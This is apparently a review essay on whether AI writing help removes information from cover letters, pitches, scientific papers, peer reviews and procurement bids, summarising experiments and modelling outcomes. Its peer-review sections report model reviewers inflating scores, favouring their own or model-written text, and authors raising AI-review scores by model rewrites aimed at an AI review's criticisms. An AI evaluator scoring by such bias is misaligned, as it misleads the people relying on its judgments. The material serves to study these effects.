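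Credentials can also be poor evidence. By Galdin and Silbert's measure, workers' visible records on Freelancer.com before ChatGPT were a very weak guide to their ability. Qian and Yu show that credentials are the best guide left when reports fail, but this helps little where credentials reveal almost nothing. Credentials may also lose value in the same way as letters. In Pal and Park's model, researchers can use AI to build their publication lists, which are a form of credential.

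### Whether manipulation ability is unrelated to quality

If manipulation ability and hidden quality have a correlation of *ρ* among applicants with the same credentials, instead of being unrelated as Qian and Yu assume, the formula in the earlier example becomes

(1 + ρs) / √(1 + s² + 2ρs)

| Correlation between manipulation ability and hidden quality | Value of the report at *s* = 0.5 | Value of the report at *s* = 3 |
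|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.19 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The assumed correlation can decide the outcome when manipulation ability varies a lot, but hardly matters when it varies little. At a spread of 3, reports remain fairly informative if the correlation is positive. If it is negative, an employer who hires the people with the best reports does worse than one who hires at random.

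*Stakes and Signals* gives some evidence of a positive correlation. In Brazil, similar students took the same standardized test either as a school accountability exam, with little at stake for them, or as an entrance exam for top universities. The score gap between richer and poorer students was wider when admission was at stake, probably because richer students prepared more. But the scores also predicted college performance better. This finding may not apply to language models, because test preparation may teach students something useful, while having a model write a letter probably doesn't make an applicant better at the job.

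The evidence on language models points more toward a negative correlation between expertise and gains from AI. Cowgill and colleagues argue that whether AI makes screening better or worse depends on whether more expert people gain more from it. In their study, ChatGPT made screening less accurate overall, which suggests that experts gained less. Cui and colleagues found that the writing tool on Freelancer.com helped weaker writers most, but also that people who had written better letters before AI spent more time editing its drafts. Skilled writers may therefore gain more when good results depend on careful editing.

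None of these studies compares applicants with the same credentials, which a direct test would require. A large employer could run such a test with its own records by checking whether, among people hired with similar credentials, those with stronger letters did better work.

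## When does help with writing remove information?

The résumé experiment by Wiles and colleagues found no clear harm from writing help, but the two Freelancer.com studies found that letters lost much of their value as evidence. Qian and Yu conclude from studies like these that better applications do not necessarily lead to better selection. Their conclusion leaves open when better applications do improve selection.

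One way to reconcile the findings is to distinguish two kinds of help. Correcting language removes mistakes that hide a worker's ability, while a tool that tailors a letter to the job does the work that used to show who had made an effort. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) makes a similar distinction and calls the harmless kind "nongenerative."

But the tools also worked on different texts. The jobseekers in the experiment corrected a profile that every employer would see, while Freelancer.com's tool wrote a new letter for each job. Nobody has compared a spelling checker and a generative model on both kinds of text in the same market, so it is hard to know whether the kind of tool or the kind of text matters more.

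### Polish and tailoring on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert considered this conflict when they decided how to score letters. A worker can perfect one letter and paste it into a hundred applications, so good English is weak evidence of effort on any one application. They still included questions about reusable qualities, because it would count against their theory if those qualities mattered to employers as much as tailoring did.

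Employers valued tailoring about four times as much as reusable qualities. Galdin and Silbert describe the value of reusable qualities as statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the standard error in their table implies that it is clearly positive. Only one of the four questions behind that estimate dealt with correct English, so it doesn't measure how much employers valued good grammar alone.

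The 2024 figures fit the reconciliation less well. The value of tailoring had fallen from $26.92 to $15.93 and that of reusable qualities from $6.58 to $3.85, about 40% in each case. If automated tailoring were the whole problem, the value of reusable qualities should not have fallen. It may not have, since the $3.85 estimate is imprecise and the true figure could be anywhere from about −$1 to $9.

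Spending more time also still improved letters that workers wrote without the platform's tool. In 2024, when the same worker spent twice as long on such a letter, it scored 0.35 points higher, compared with 0.43 points before ChatGPT. Many letters therefore still contained evidence of effort, but employers could not tell which ones.

### Who gains most from the help

Cowgill and colleagues offer a more general condition. In their model, the quality of a pitch is

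s = a + e + g + ε

Here *a* is effort, *e* is expertise, *g* is the boost the writer gets from AI, and *ε* is luck. The reader wants to know *e* but sees only *s*. Everyone in the model chooses the same effort, so the reader can allow for it. As in Qian and Yu's model, a boost that is the same for everybody removes no information. The loss depends on how the boost varies and whether experts get more of it.

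Suppose expertise, the boost and luck each have a standard deviation of 1, and luck is unrelated to the other two.

| Correlation between expertise and the boost | Variation in expertise that the reader cannot infer |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 50% |
| −0.5 | 88% |
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.37 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 44% |

If the boost from AI is unrelated to expertise, pitches become less informative, because the reader has one more possible explanation for a good pitch. AI makes pitches more informative only when the correlation between expertise and the boost is above about 0.37, because experts then pull far enough ahead that luck matters less. Cowgill and colleagues prove that there can be an exception when AI helps non-experts so much that the worst pitches come from experts, but they doubt that this happens in practice.

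This calculation adds luck to the earlier one for manipulation ability. Luck matters because if pitches revealed expertise perfectly to begin with, AI could only make them less informative.

In their model, Cowgill and colleagues assume that a writer's luck is the same with and without AI. This leaves out the effect Wiles and colleagues were interested in. A good programmer's spelling mistakes count as bad luck in the model, because they have nothing to do with programming. If a tool halved the variance of luck and did nothing else, the share of variation that the reader cannot infer would fall from 50% to 33%.

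Writing help can therefore add information about ability by removing differences between texts when those differences never reflected ability. It removes information if it shrinks differences that did reflect ability or adds new ones that don't. A spelling checker probably mostly removes irrelevant differences. A generative model can have all three effects at once, so its overall effect has to be measured.

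### Pitches to employers and investors

Cowgill and colleagues ran their experiment in spring and summer 2023 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The 343 writers were either job candidates with experience in data science or management consulting, or entrepreneurs with experience in retail or education. Each wrote one pitch in their own field and one in the other, so each person wrote as both an expert and a non-expert. They wrote each pitch unaided, then could use ChatGPT to rewrite it.

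The 801 judges had experience hiring or investing in the relevant field. Each read eight pitches, knowing which writers had access to ChatGPT, and estimated the chance that each writer was an expert.

ChatGPT made the prose much more sophisticated, raising it from the reading level of a high-school senior to that of a college senior. But the judges' average quality rating rose only from 2.83 to 2.91 out of 5, and the variance of the ratings fell by about 9%. On average, the judges put the chance that a writer was an expert at 45% with or without ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, however, they would have paid about $2 more for a background check or market research, up from $37.

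ChatGPT clearly made the judges more cautious, but the evidence that it made them less accurate is weaker. The headline result is that it lowered screening accuracy by 4% to 9%. The 4% is a rise in the judges' uncertainty, and the 9% is a rise in their squared errors on a logarithmic scale, which gives a lot of weight to changes among small errors. The average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With ChatGPT, the judges made fewer of the most accurate guesses (19% of all guesses, down from 22%), but also slightly fewer of the least accurate ones (16%, down from 17%).

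The judges also had little accuracy to lose. About half the pitches came from experts, so answering "50%" every time would have given an average squared error of 0.25. The judges' error was higher than that even when nobody had ChatGPT. They could tell experts from non-experts slightly better than chance, but were far too confident.

Cowgill and colleagues tested the theory by comparing how much ChatGPT helped experts and non-experts. They estimate that it helped non-experts slightly more overall, though the evidence is borderline (p = 0.07). The pattern was much clearer when they separated writers by country. Among writers from English-speaking countries, non-experts gained more, and errors on the logarithmic scale rose by about 17%. Among writers from other countries, experts gained more, and errors fell by about as much.

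Cowgill and colleagues suggest that someone who has worked in education for years knows the field's English terms, even if their general English is poor, and can use them to steer ChatGPT. A non-expert with poor English has neither the terms nor the general English to do this. This is plausible, and the experts' pitches did change more in the rewrite. But according to the theory, ratings should also rise more in the group where experts gain more, and they rose less.

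Every pitch written with ChatGPT was also a second draft, so some of the change may come from having another try rather than from ChatGPT.

### Cover letters for real companies

In spring 2024, Abbas Nejad and colleagues gave 137 students at two Dutch universities about an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at one of four companies. Only a randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT 3.5, then the best free version. Two recruiters from the company graded each letter without knowing about the experiment. The students were about to graduate and looking for work, and recruiters could ask to be put in touch with the best of them.

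Letters that students wrote with ChatGPT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than letters written without it, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The gain was 0.32 standard deviations near the bottom of the score range and smaller near the top, so the scores of weak and strong letters became more alike.

The experiment was small, so the lack of extra interview invitations is weak evidence. Recruiters gave 28% of the applications from students without ChatGPT a high chance of an interview. For students with ChatGPT, the estimates are consistent with anything from about 14% to 48%.

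Abbas Nejad and colleagues' explanation is that ChatGPT improved the standard passages but not the section on motivation, which is close to the distinction between polish and tailoring. The students had tried to improve that section, since their messages to ChatGPT mentioned it more than any other. But the measured gain was 0.15 standard deviations for motivation and 0.25 for introductions, a gap that could be due to chance. A newer model might also do better.

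In the second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues showed 12 of the letters to 401 recruiters on Prolific, about two-thirds of them in the United Kingdom and the rest elsewhere in Europe. Some recruiters knew which letters ChatGPT had helped with, while others knew only that it had helped with some of them. When the recruiters in the second group guessed which ones, they were right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

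Knowing whether an applicant had used ChatGPT made no significant difference to how recruiters rated letters written with it. But recruiters rated the best unaided letters 0.24 standard deviations higher when they knew this, and their likelihood of giving the applicant a high chance of an interview rose from 60% to roughly 77%, going by the published estimates. Since the text was identical in both cases, recruiters were learning more about the applicant from a good letter when they knew the applicant had written it alone.

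This is good evidence that generative help hides something recruiters care about, but it comes from only 12 letters. Just two of them were strong letters written without ChatGPT, and a different pair might have changed the result.

Abbas Nejad and colleagues also model a labor market in which some applicants use a tool that improves weak letters more than strong ones, and firms can't tell who used it. They estimate that the value produced by matching workers to firms falls by up to 6%. The loss is largest when about 30% of applicants use the tool, and is about 4% when half of them do.

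The loss of information then shrinks as use spreads, and would disappear if everybody used the tool. In the model, the tool narrows the differences in quality between letters without changing their ranking, so once firms know that every applicant had help, they can work out what each would have written alone. Evidence from Freelancer.com gives some reason to doubt that real tools preserve the ranking, because extra effort there lowered the scores of letters written with the platform's tool. If a tool changes which applicants write the better letters, universal use won't restore the lost information.

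### Complex prose in scientific papers

In science, the help is often with language, which counts as harmless under the reconciliation. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analyzed 2.1 million preprints (papers that researchers post online, often before peer review) from three large archives, dated January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI assistance, the team compared the words in each abstract with those in older abstracts and in versions rewritten by GPT-3.5.

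After researchers' first model-assisted paper appeared, their output rose by 36% in the archive for physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% in biology and 60% in the social sciences, compared with similar researchers who had not adopted a model. Across groups, the increase ranged from 23.7% among people with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3% among biologists with Asian names at Asian institutions. Names are a crude guide to first language, but we would expect this pattern if models remove a language barrier.

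Kusumegi and colleagues then measured how complex the writing was by the length of its sentences and words. Among papers without signs of AI, more complex prose was associated with a higher chance of having been published in a journal or at a conference by June 2024, but among model-assisted papers it was associated with a lower chance. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024.

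Complex prose had apparently become a rough sign that a writer had command of the subject, and language models let people produce it without that command. Help with writing therefore removed a difference between texts that had reflected quality. This result fits the general condition, that help removes information whenever it removes such a difference, better than the simpler idea that this happens only with tailored writing, because complex prose is not tailored to anything.

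A reversed signal can still be useful to a reader who knows which papers had help. Suppose complex prose raises a paper's chances by 10 percentage points in one group and lowers them by 10 in another group of the same size. An editor who can tell the groups apart learns as much from the prose as before. An editor who can't learns very little, because the two effects cancel out. The recruiters who could not identify ChatGPT's letters had the same problem.

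Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused any of this. Productive researchers post more papers, which gives them more chances to be flagged, and this could account for part of the rise in output. The detector also misses authors who edit a model's text heavily. The most complex papers it flags may therefore come from the authors who edited least, and their carelessness could explain the reversal. Either way, the prose is still evidence about the author, but of a different kind from before.

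Reviewers can still check the argument itself, but that gets harder as the number of papers grows and they have less time for each.

### How capable the model is

All these studies used language models from 2024 or earlier, and the effect may change as language models improve. *Performance Manipulation* describes this possible change with a model of contests in which people can do two kinds of work. Creative work produces more when an able person does it. Mechanistic work, such as trying many standard settings for a program, produces the same result whoever does it, and AI makes it more productive.

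Suppose an hour of creative work adds 2 points to a weak contestant's result and 5 to a strong one's. If an hour of mechanistic work adds only 1 point for either, both do creative work and the strong contestant wins. If AI raises that to 3 points, the weak contestant switches to mechanistic work, but the strong one still does better with creative work. At 6 points, both do mechanistic work and get the same result. The full model lets people mix the two kinds of work, but it also has two thresholds for how productive mechanistic work is. Results separate everyone by ability below the lower threshold and nobody above the upper one. Between the two, only the more able contestants stand out.

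This could explain why writing help looks harmless in one study and damaging in another. A tool that corrects spelling is below the lower threshold for most jobs, while a tool that writes the whole letter may be above the upper threshold for a small coding job. The upper threshold also depends on the most able people, so it would rise if AI made those people better at creative work and fall if relying on AI eroded their skills.

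The evidence covers only the part of the theory that few people dispute, which is that results reflected ability when AI was weak. It comes from about 1,500 programs submitted to 28 contests between 2010 and 2021 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. A language model counted the creative and mechanistic techniques in each program. Expert contestants used about 50% more creative techniques than others but a similar number of mechanistic ones, and their results were about 4% better. The programs all predate ChatGPT, and they cannot show where the thresholds are or whether current models have passed them.

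The measures also have problems. Only about 3% of contest entries had public code, and Kaggle decides who counts as an expert partly by how popular their shared code is. The theory assumes that AI doesn't help with creative work, and that assumption becomes harder to defend with each generation of models.

### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies combined randomly assigned access to generative help with a measure of how well people then did the work. A platform like Freelancer.com could do both. It could randomly divide job postings into three groups, in which applicants have no AI help, a tool that only corrects language, or a generative model. The platform would have to keep applicants from using outside chatbots, perhaps by supervising their writing. Employers would know which kind of help was available and would need some months to learn how much to trust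 the letters.

The platform should also measure the work of applicants whom employers did not choose. A worker who gets a job despite a weak letter probably has some other strength, so studying only successful applicants makes letters look less informative than they are. This is affordable for small coding jobs. At about $110 a job, paying 2,000 randomly chosen applicants to do the work would cost around $220,000. That sample should be large enough to detect a fall in the correlation between letter quality and work quality from, say, 0.4 to 0.2.

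If the reconciliation is right, corrected letters should predict good work at least as well as unaided letters, and generated letters should predict it less well. If corrected letters also predicted good work less well, even spelling would have been a useful signal. If generated letters predicted it as well as unaided letters, the decline on Freelancer.com would need another explanation, such as the sharp rise in applications.

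## Do model readers prefer model text or better text?

The résumé audits left open whether models are biased toward model-written text or choose the better text. Peer review allows a better test because three or four people usually review each ICLR paper, so researchers can compare how reviewers with and without a model's help rated the same paper.

### The apparent favoritism

Sharma and colleagues analyzed 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. NeurIPS and ICML make few rejected papers public, so the main results come from ICLR in 2024 and 2025.

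Their detector treats the words in a document as a mixture of two sources:

(1 − α)P + αQ

Here *P* is how often each word appears in human text, *Q* is how often it appears in text that a model has paraphrased, and *α* is the model's share of the document. The detector uses the frequencies of many words to find the *α* that best fits the document. Suppose a word appears once per 10,000 words in human text and 11 times in model text. If it appears 3 times per 10,000 words in a paper, the estimate of *α* from that word alone is 20%, which is above the 15% threshold for counting the paper as model-assisted.

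| Average rating at ICLR (1–10) | Human review | Model-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| Model-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

Model-assisted reviews gave higher ratings to both kinds of paper, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for model-assisted papers. Adjusting for research area barely changed this figure (95% interval: 0.22 to 0.53). At this stage, reviewers who used models seemed to favor authors who also used them.

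### Comparing reviews of the same paper

The averages in the table come from different papers, and the model-assisted papers that got model-assisted reviews may have been better than the rest. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared reviews of the same paper, using the 10,945 papers that had at least one model-assisted review and one human review. Model-assisted reviews gave scores 0.34 points higher than human reviews for model-assisted papers and 0.24 points higher for other papers. The difference between these gaps reduces the apparent favoritism from 0.38 points to 0.10, and the evidence for the remaining 0.10 is borderline (p = 0.058).

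Paper quality may explain the remaining difference. Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper, used its score as a rough measure of quality, and compared the other reviews. For papers with a score of 3 or less, model-assisted reviews gave ratings 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did. For better papers, the two kinds of review gave similar ratings. Model-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group but only 2.2% of the strongest, so they benefited more often from the higher ratings that model-assisted reviews gave to all weak papers.

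A rough calculation suggests this is enough to explain the remaining 0.10. About 52% of the model-assisted papers in this analysis were in the weakest group, compared with 28% of the others. If model-assisted reviews added 0.45 points in that group and nothing elsewhere, model-assisted papers would gain about 0.11 points more than the others on average, even if no reviewer cared who had written them.

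The evidence is less clear for middling papers. When Sharma and colleagues compared different papers with a quality score of 5 or 6, they still found about 0.5 points of extra generosity toward model-assisted ones. Comparing reviews of the same paper gave +0.08 for papers with a 5 and −0.09 for those with a 6. The same-paper comparison is more trustworthy, but each of its figures depends on only about 65 model-assisted papers. Among accepted papers, the estimate was 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.39. The data are therefore consistent with either no favoritism or a modest amount.

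Human scores may not be a neutral measure of quality either. Human reviewers rated weak model-assisted papers about a point lower than other weak papers. The model-assisted papers may have been worse, or the reviewers may have disliked the prose. If they disliked the prose, model-assisted reviews look generous partly because the human reviews were harsh.

### Reviews without a human reviewer

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 ICLR 2025 papers, 60 of them model-assisted, to see how a model would rate papers without a person choosing the score. Its ratings were higher than human reviewers' ratings by 2.25 points for model-assisted papers and 1.62 points for the others, which again looks like favoritism.

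But GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7. A reviewer who gave every paper a 6.5 would exceed the human averages in the table by 2.35 points for model-assisted papers and 1.38 for human papers, despite treating both groups the same. Human reviewers had rated accepted papers about equally whether or not they were model-assisted, and among those papers GPT-4o's apparent favoritism disappeared.

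GPT-4o's ratings barely rose with quality, which also made them of little use for choosing papers. It would have recommended weak papers that people rejected. When it acted as the area chair, who reads the reviews and recommends a decision, it was much harsher than the conference, accepting 19% of a sample of papers of which the conference had accepted 47%. It is hard to explain by a preference for model prose why it was lenient as a reviewer but harsh as an area chair.

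Newer models differ greatly in how generously they score papers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six of them rate 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027. When every paper carried a statement that its authors had used no AI, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave an average of 8.1 out of 10 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 4.0. Flash would have given at least a weak accept to 96% of the papers, and Haiku to 7%. Not all models still inflate scores, but neither of these two would help much in choosing which quarter of the papers to accept.

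Human involvement reduced the problem considerably. In the conference data, model-assisted reviews separated good papers from bad ones better than reviews by GPT-4o alone. They agreed with the final decision 74% of the time, compared with 78% for human reviews. Sharma and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have lowered the model's score, asked it to be more critical, or used it only to expand on criticisms they already had, but the data can't show which.

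Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found a similar weakness in ICLR 2026 reviews that a detector classed as AI-generated. An accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one 82% of the time, and a higher average AI score 71% of the time. This gap probably overstates the difference in judgment, since most papers had more human scores than AI scores to average and area chairs may have ignored reviews that looked generated.

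The only large randomized test with real decisions took place at ICML 2026. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to a policy that banned language models or one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores differed by 0.01 points.

This doesn't show that model assistance has no effect on scores, because many reviewers broke the ban. A detector classed 52% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 37% under the looser policy. If assistance raises a rating by 0.25 points, as the ICLR averages suggest, this difference of 15 percentage points in use would raise the average by only about 0.04. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the policy mattered more for model-written papers.

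### Papers that a model wrote alone

The strongest evidence against the quality explanation comes from a simulation in *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The study took 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR and had DeepSeek models write a paper on the same keywords as each one. Another DeepSeek model then played the reviewers, the area chair and the authors replying to the reviews.

The simulated reviewers preferred the model's paper in 66% of pairs and the human one in 26%. They accepted 78% of the model-written papers and 49% of the human ones. This is especially worrying because the models ran no experiments. To save time, Li and colleagues had them predict the results and write the papers as if the experiments had been done.

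Thirteen people with graduate-level training in computer science then compared 15 of the pairs without knowing which paper a human had written. Two of them judged each pair. The judges preferred the human paper in 56.7% of comparisons and the model's in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

These percentages represent 17, 10 and 3 judgments out of 30. If people had chosen at random whenever they had a preference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 would occur about a quarter of the time. The 15 pairs were those in which the reviewer model had most strongly preferred the model's paper. If a reviewer makes random errors, many of the largest will occur in such pairs, so people would probably have agreed with it more often on a random sample. Six of the 13 people had never reviewed a paper, and three were among the paper's authors.

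Li and colleagues removed the figures and appendices from the human papers to make the two kinds look alike, which should have put the human papers at a disadvantage. Even so, people agreed with the model only a third of the time on the pairs where its preference was strongest. This is good evidence that the model reviewer overrated some model-written papers, but it can't show by how much in general.

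This is compatible with the ICLR findings, which concern model-assisted papers and reviewers who could overrule the model. In the simulation, models did everything on both sides. The reviewer model was also better than GPT-4o at recognizing quality. When Li and colleagues tested it on 50 accepted and 50 rejected papers by people, it predicted the decision correctly 74% of the time, though they had left out most borderline cases. A model can apparently be useful for comparing papers by people and still overrate papers by models.

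### When only the wording changes

A fairer test of whether model readers prefer model text keeps the research the same and changes only the prose. Li and colleagues had a model rephrase human papers paragraph by paragraph. After it had rephrased 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite whole papers with no human oversight and no new research, and scores from AI reviewers rose by 0.45 points.

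Some of this gain may be deserved, because clear writing helps readers, and conferences score papers on presentation. The rewriting model in the second experiment had also seen an AI review of the original, so it could respond to that review's criticisms, for instance by describing the same results more favorably. The experiment shows that authors can raise their scores without doing better research, but we can't attribute the whole rise to a preference for model prose.

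### How much self-preference remains after fair comparisons

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng drew attention to self-preference in 2024, when they found that models better at recognizing their own news summaries also favored them more. But a model that writes the best summaries should favor its own, so later studies have tried to separate bias from good judgment.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with checkable answers. On math problems where only one of the two answers being compared was right, Qwen2.5-72B, a large open-weight model, was correct 97% of the time when it preferred its own answer. When its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answer was seldom the wrong one.

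A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognize the right answer, so choosing its own wrong answer isn't necessarily self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore checked how models judged other models' wrong answers to the same questions. On a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B had a 62% chance of choosing its own wrong answer over a right one and a 43% chance of choosing another model's, so only the difference of 19 percentage points is self-preference.

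Across repeats of four earlier studies, this comparison eliminated about 90% of the measured self-preference. For the news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones. That removes much of the original evidence for self-preference in those two models, although GPT-5 judged which summaries were inferior and may have had its own preferences. The larger Qwen models still clearly favored their own output.

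This comparison removes any general preference a judge has for model prose, because both wrong answers come from models. It can show whether applicants would gain by using the employer's model, but not whether they would lose by writing without one. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) has a related problem. It proposes subtracting an independent "gold" judgment of quality from the model's own score. In the data that Roytburg and colleagues reused from it, three other models supplied those judgments. If those three models all favor model prose, the subtraction removes that preference from the measured bias.

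The choice of comparison can change which models look biased. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of open-weight models judged one another's answers. No model judged its own text, but some judged text from another model in the same family.

| Family that wrote the answer | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in points |
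|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62% | 54% | 8 |
| Gemma 2 | 54% | 46% | 8 |
| Yi 1.5 | 50% | 42% | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54% | 51% | 3 |

The usual way to measure a judge's bias toward its own model family is to compare how it rates that family's answers with how it rates the others'. By that measure, Qwen's judge had a bias of 16 points and Yi's had none, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The table instead compares how different judges rate the same answers, which gives almost the same bias for both.

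Awuni and colleagues found an average self-preference bias of 6.7 points, which was no smaller after they adjusted for human judgments of quality. Żatuchin found a bias of only 1.9 points for product, paper and film descriptions, so self-preference may depend on the kind of text. All four model families date from 2024, and their judges reversed more than half of their decisions when the two answers swapped places.

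### Recognition, familiarity or shared taste

A model may favor its own text because it recognizes the text as its own, or because the phrasing is familiar, as Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its own text tends to consist of words it rates as likely. But models from different companies may also have learned similar preferences in prose, in which case each would favor the others' text too.

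Awuni and colleagues found some evidence that familiarity helps explain why judges prefer text from their own model family. Judges assigned each word fragment about twice the probability when the text came from their own family, and controlling for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. This is a correlation, though, so the judges may have preferred some other quality that the predictable text happened to have.

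Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in phrasing by having ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each pick 20 ingredients for a story from the same list of 200 sentences. The models then rated one another's selections. Each model's habits were recognizable enough that, about half the time, a simple program could identify which of the ten had made a selection. But the models did not favor their own selections once Chae and colleagues allowed for quality and set aside two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

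This suggests that much of self-preference comes from wording. Recognition may still play a part, because a model may find its own prose easier to recognize than its own choices from a list. When Chae and colleagues labeled each selection with its supposed source, those labeled "your own" scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than those labeled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Models seem to reward text they believe is their own, but they may rarely form that belief in a blind comparison.

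Model readers don't reward AI authorship as such. Leysen and colleagues changed only the statement in each paper about how its authors had used AI. All six reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work, but saying that AI had polished the writing made no significant difference. A model reader can therefore prefer model-like prose and still rate a paper lower for admitting that a model did the research.

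The simulated papers offer some evidence that different models prefer similar text. DeepSeek's models wrote the papers, but when Li and colleagues repeated the reviews on three topics, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 also scored them above the human papers. The advantage was 0.18 points with GPT-4o, 0.26 with DeepSeek and 0.35 with Gemini. If self-preference were the main cause, the advantage should have been largest with DeepSeek.

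### A test that could settle it

A decisive experiment would use papers whose quality researchers can establish without a model. Human reviews alone are not enough. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a flaw that researchers had inserted. Researchers could instead insert known errors in half the papers, or rerun the papers' experiments, and then check whether reviewers' scores reflect the result.

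Each paper would need four versions with the same content: the original, a professional editor's revision, and revisions by two current models from different companies. Both models would review all four. If their ratings depend mainly on clarity, the editor's version should do about as well as the models' revisions, provided that people find them equally clear. If they favor model prose in general, both should rate either model's revision above the editor's. If familiarity or recognition matters most, each should rate its own revision highest. The inserted errors would also show whether reviewers overlook more mistakes when a model has revised the text.

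A conference could measure the effect on real decisions by building an experiment into a process it already uses. AAAI, another large AI conference, attached an AI-generated review to each of 22,977 papers in its 2026 edition for the committee members making the decisions. With the authors' consent, the conference could generate one review of the original paper and another of a model's revision, then show the committee one of the two at random. The committee would still judge the original paper, so any difference in acceptance rates between the two groups would come from the AI review. With 5,000 papers in each group and an acceptance rate of about 27%, the conference could reliably detect a change of around 2.5 percentage points.

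## Do the findings hold in procurement and admissions?

Most of the evidence comes from hiring platforms and scientific conferences, because they keep records that researchers can study. For procurement, there seems to be no published study that compares bids written with and without a language model and tracks which ones win the contract. The evidence there comes instead from official guidance, legal disputes and research on grant applications. There is more evidence on admissions, because two studies from 2026 use universities' own application files.

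### How public buyers choose a bid

A public body that needs a service, such as office cleaning, publishes its requirements and explains how it will compare bids. Under a common method, evaluators give marks for price and for written quality, and the highest total wins. The written part explains who will do the work, how the supplier will train staff and what happens when something goes wrong. American agencies often rate past performance as well when they compare bids, while British buyers more often treat experience as a condition of entry.

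Unlike an applicant's cover letter, a supplier's plan can be written into a contract, and the buyer can then withhold payment or end the contract if the supplier breaks its promises. The buyer can also ask earlier clients whether the supplier delivered, and the supplier can't use a language model to change their answers. Losing bidders can challenge the award, so evaluators have to be able to justify their marks.

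These safeguards work best on specific promises. A buyer can easily check whether the cleaners arrive by six, but can hardly enforce "a proactive approach." The British law firm Trowers & Hamlins warns that AI-drafted bids can be too generic and promise too much. A contract gives the buyer a remedy if the winner promised too much, but not much of one if the promises were vague. A challenge is also limited, because the tribunal mostly asks whether the buyer followed the law and its own criteria, not whether the winner can do what it wrote.

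### When every bid reads equally well

Suppose a council gives 60 marks for written quality and 40 for price. The cheapest bidder gets all 40 price marks, and every other bidder gets

40 × (lowest price / own price)

Three firms bid. When they write their own plans, the evaluators give the plans 90%, 70% and 60% of the quality marks. If all three firms use language models instead, each plan earns 88%.

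| Firm | Price | Price marks | Quality marks, unaided | Total, unaided | Quality marks, with models | Total, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | £1.2 million | 30 | 54 | 84 | 53 | 83 |
| Middling | £1.0 million | 36 | 42 | 78 | 53 | 89 |
| Weak | £0.9 million | 40 | 36 | 76 | 53 | 93 |

Quality still carries 60% of the marks, but it no longer separates the bidders, so the cheapest one wins. This can happen even if the plans still differ. The strong firm led the weak one by 18 quality marks and trailed it by 10 price marks, so it loses once the gap in quality marks shrinks by more than 44%.

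The council could respond by giving more weight to past performance. Suppose it moves 20 of the 60 quality marks to references, and the firms' records differ as much as their unaided plans did. The strong firm would then gain only 6 marks on the weak one, too few to win. It would win only if references carried more than 33 marks, and at that weight a new firm with no record would have little chance.

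Choosing on price does no harm if the contract describes the work completely and the buyer can enforce it. Otherwise, the buyer may choose a firm that is cheap because it will do worse work. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, work shifted to cheaper, less able people for a similar reason.

It is unknown whether bids are becoming more alike. In *Slowing Down Public Sector AI Adoption*, Jaffer expects most small firms to rely on the same tools, which would narrow the range of ideas that buyers see. Jaffer argues for this effect but does not measure it.

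### What suppliers may do, and how many bid

The UK government's *PPN 017*, its guidance on AI in procurement, does not prohibit suppliers from drafting bids with AI. Officials compare the risks to those of a supplier hiring a professional bid writer, and suggest that buyers ask suppliers to disclose their use of AI. Firms with money could always pay someone to write their bids, so a polished bid never reflected only the firm's own competence. Language models make similar help available to firms that couldn't afford it.

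The same guidance lists suppliers' being able to bid for more contracts as a benefit. Buyers would then have more to read, and the guidance advises them to allow extra time, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Cabinet Office had already suggested planning for more responses in an earlier version. In the United States, *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026), from George Mason University's Baroni Center, describes proposal volumes as still rising but gives no figures. Nothing published on procurement is comparable to Galdin and Silbert's counts of applications per job.

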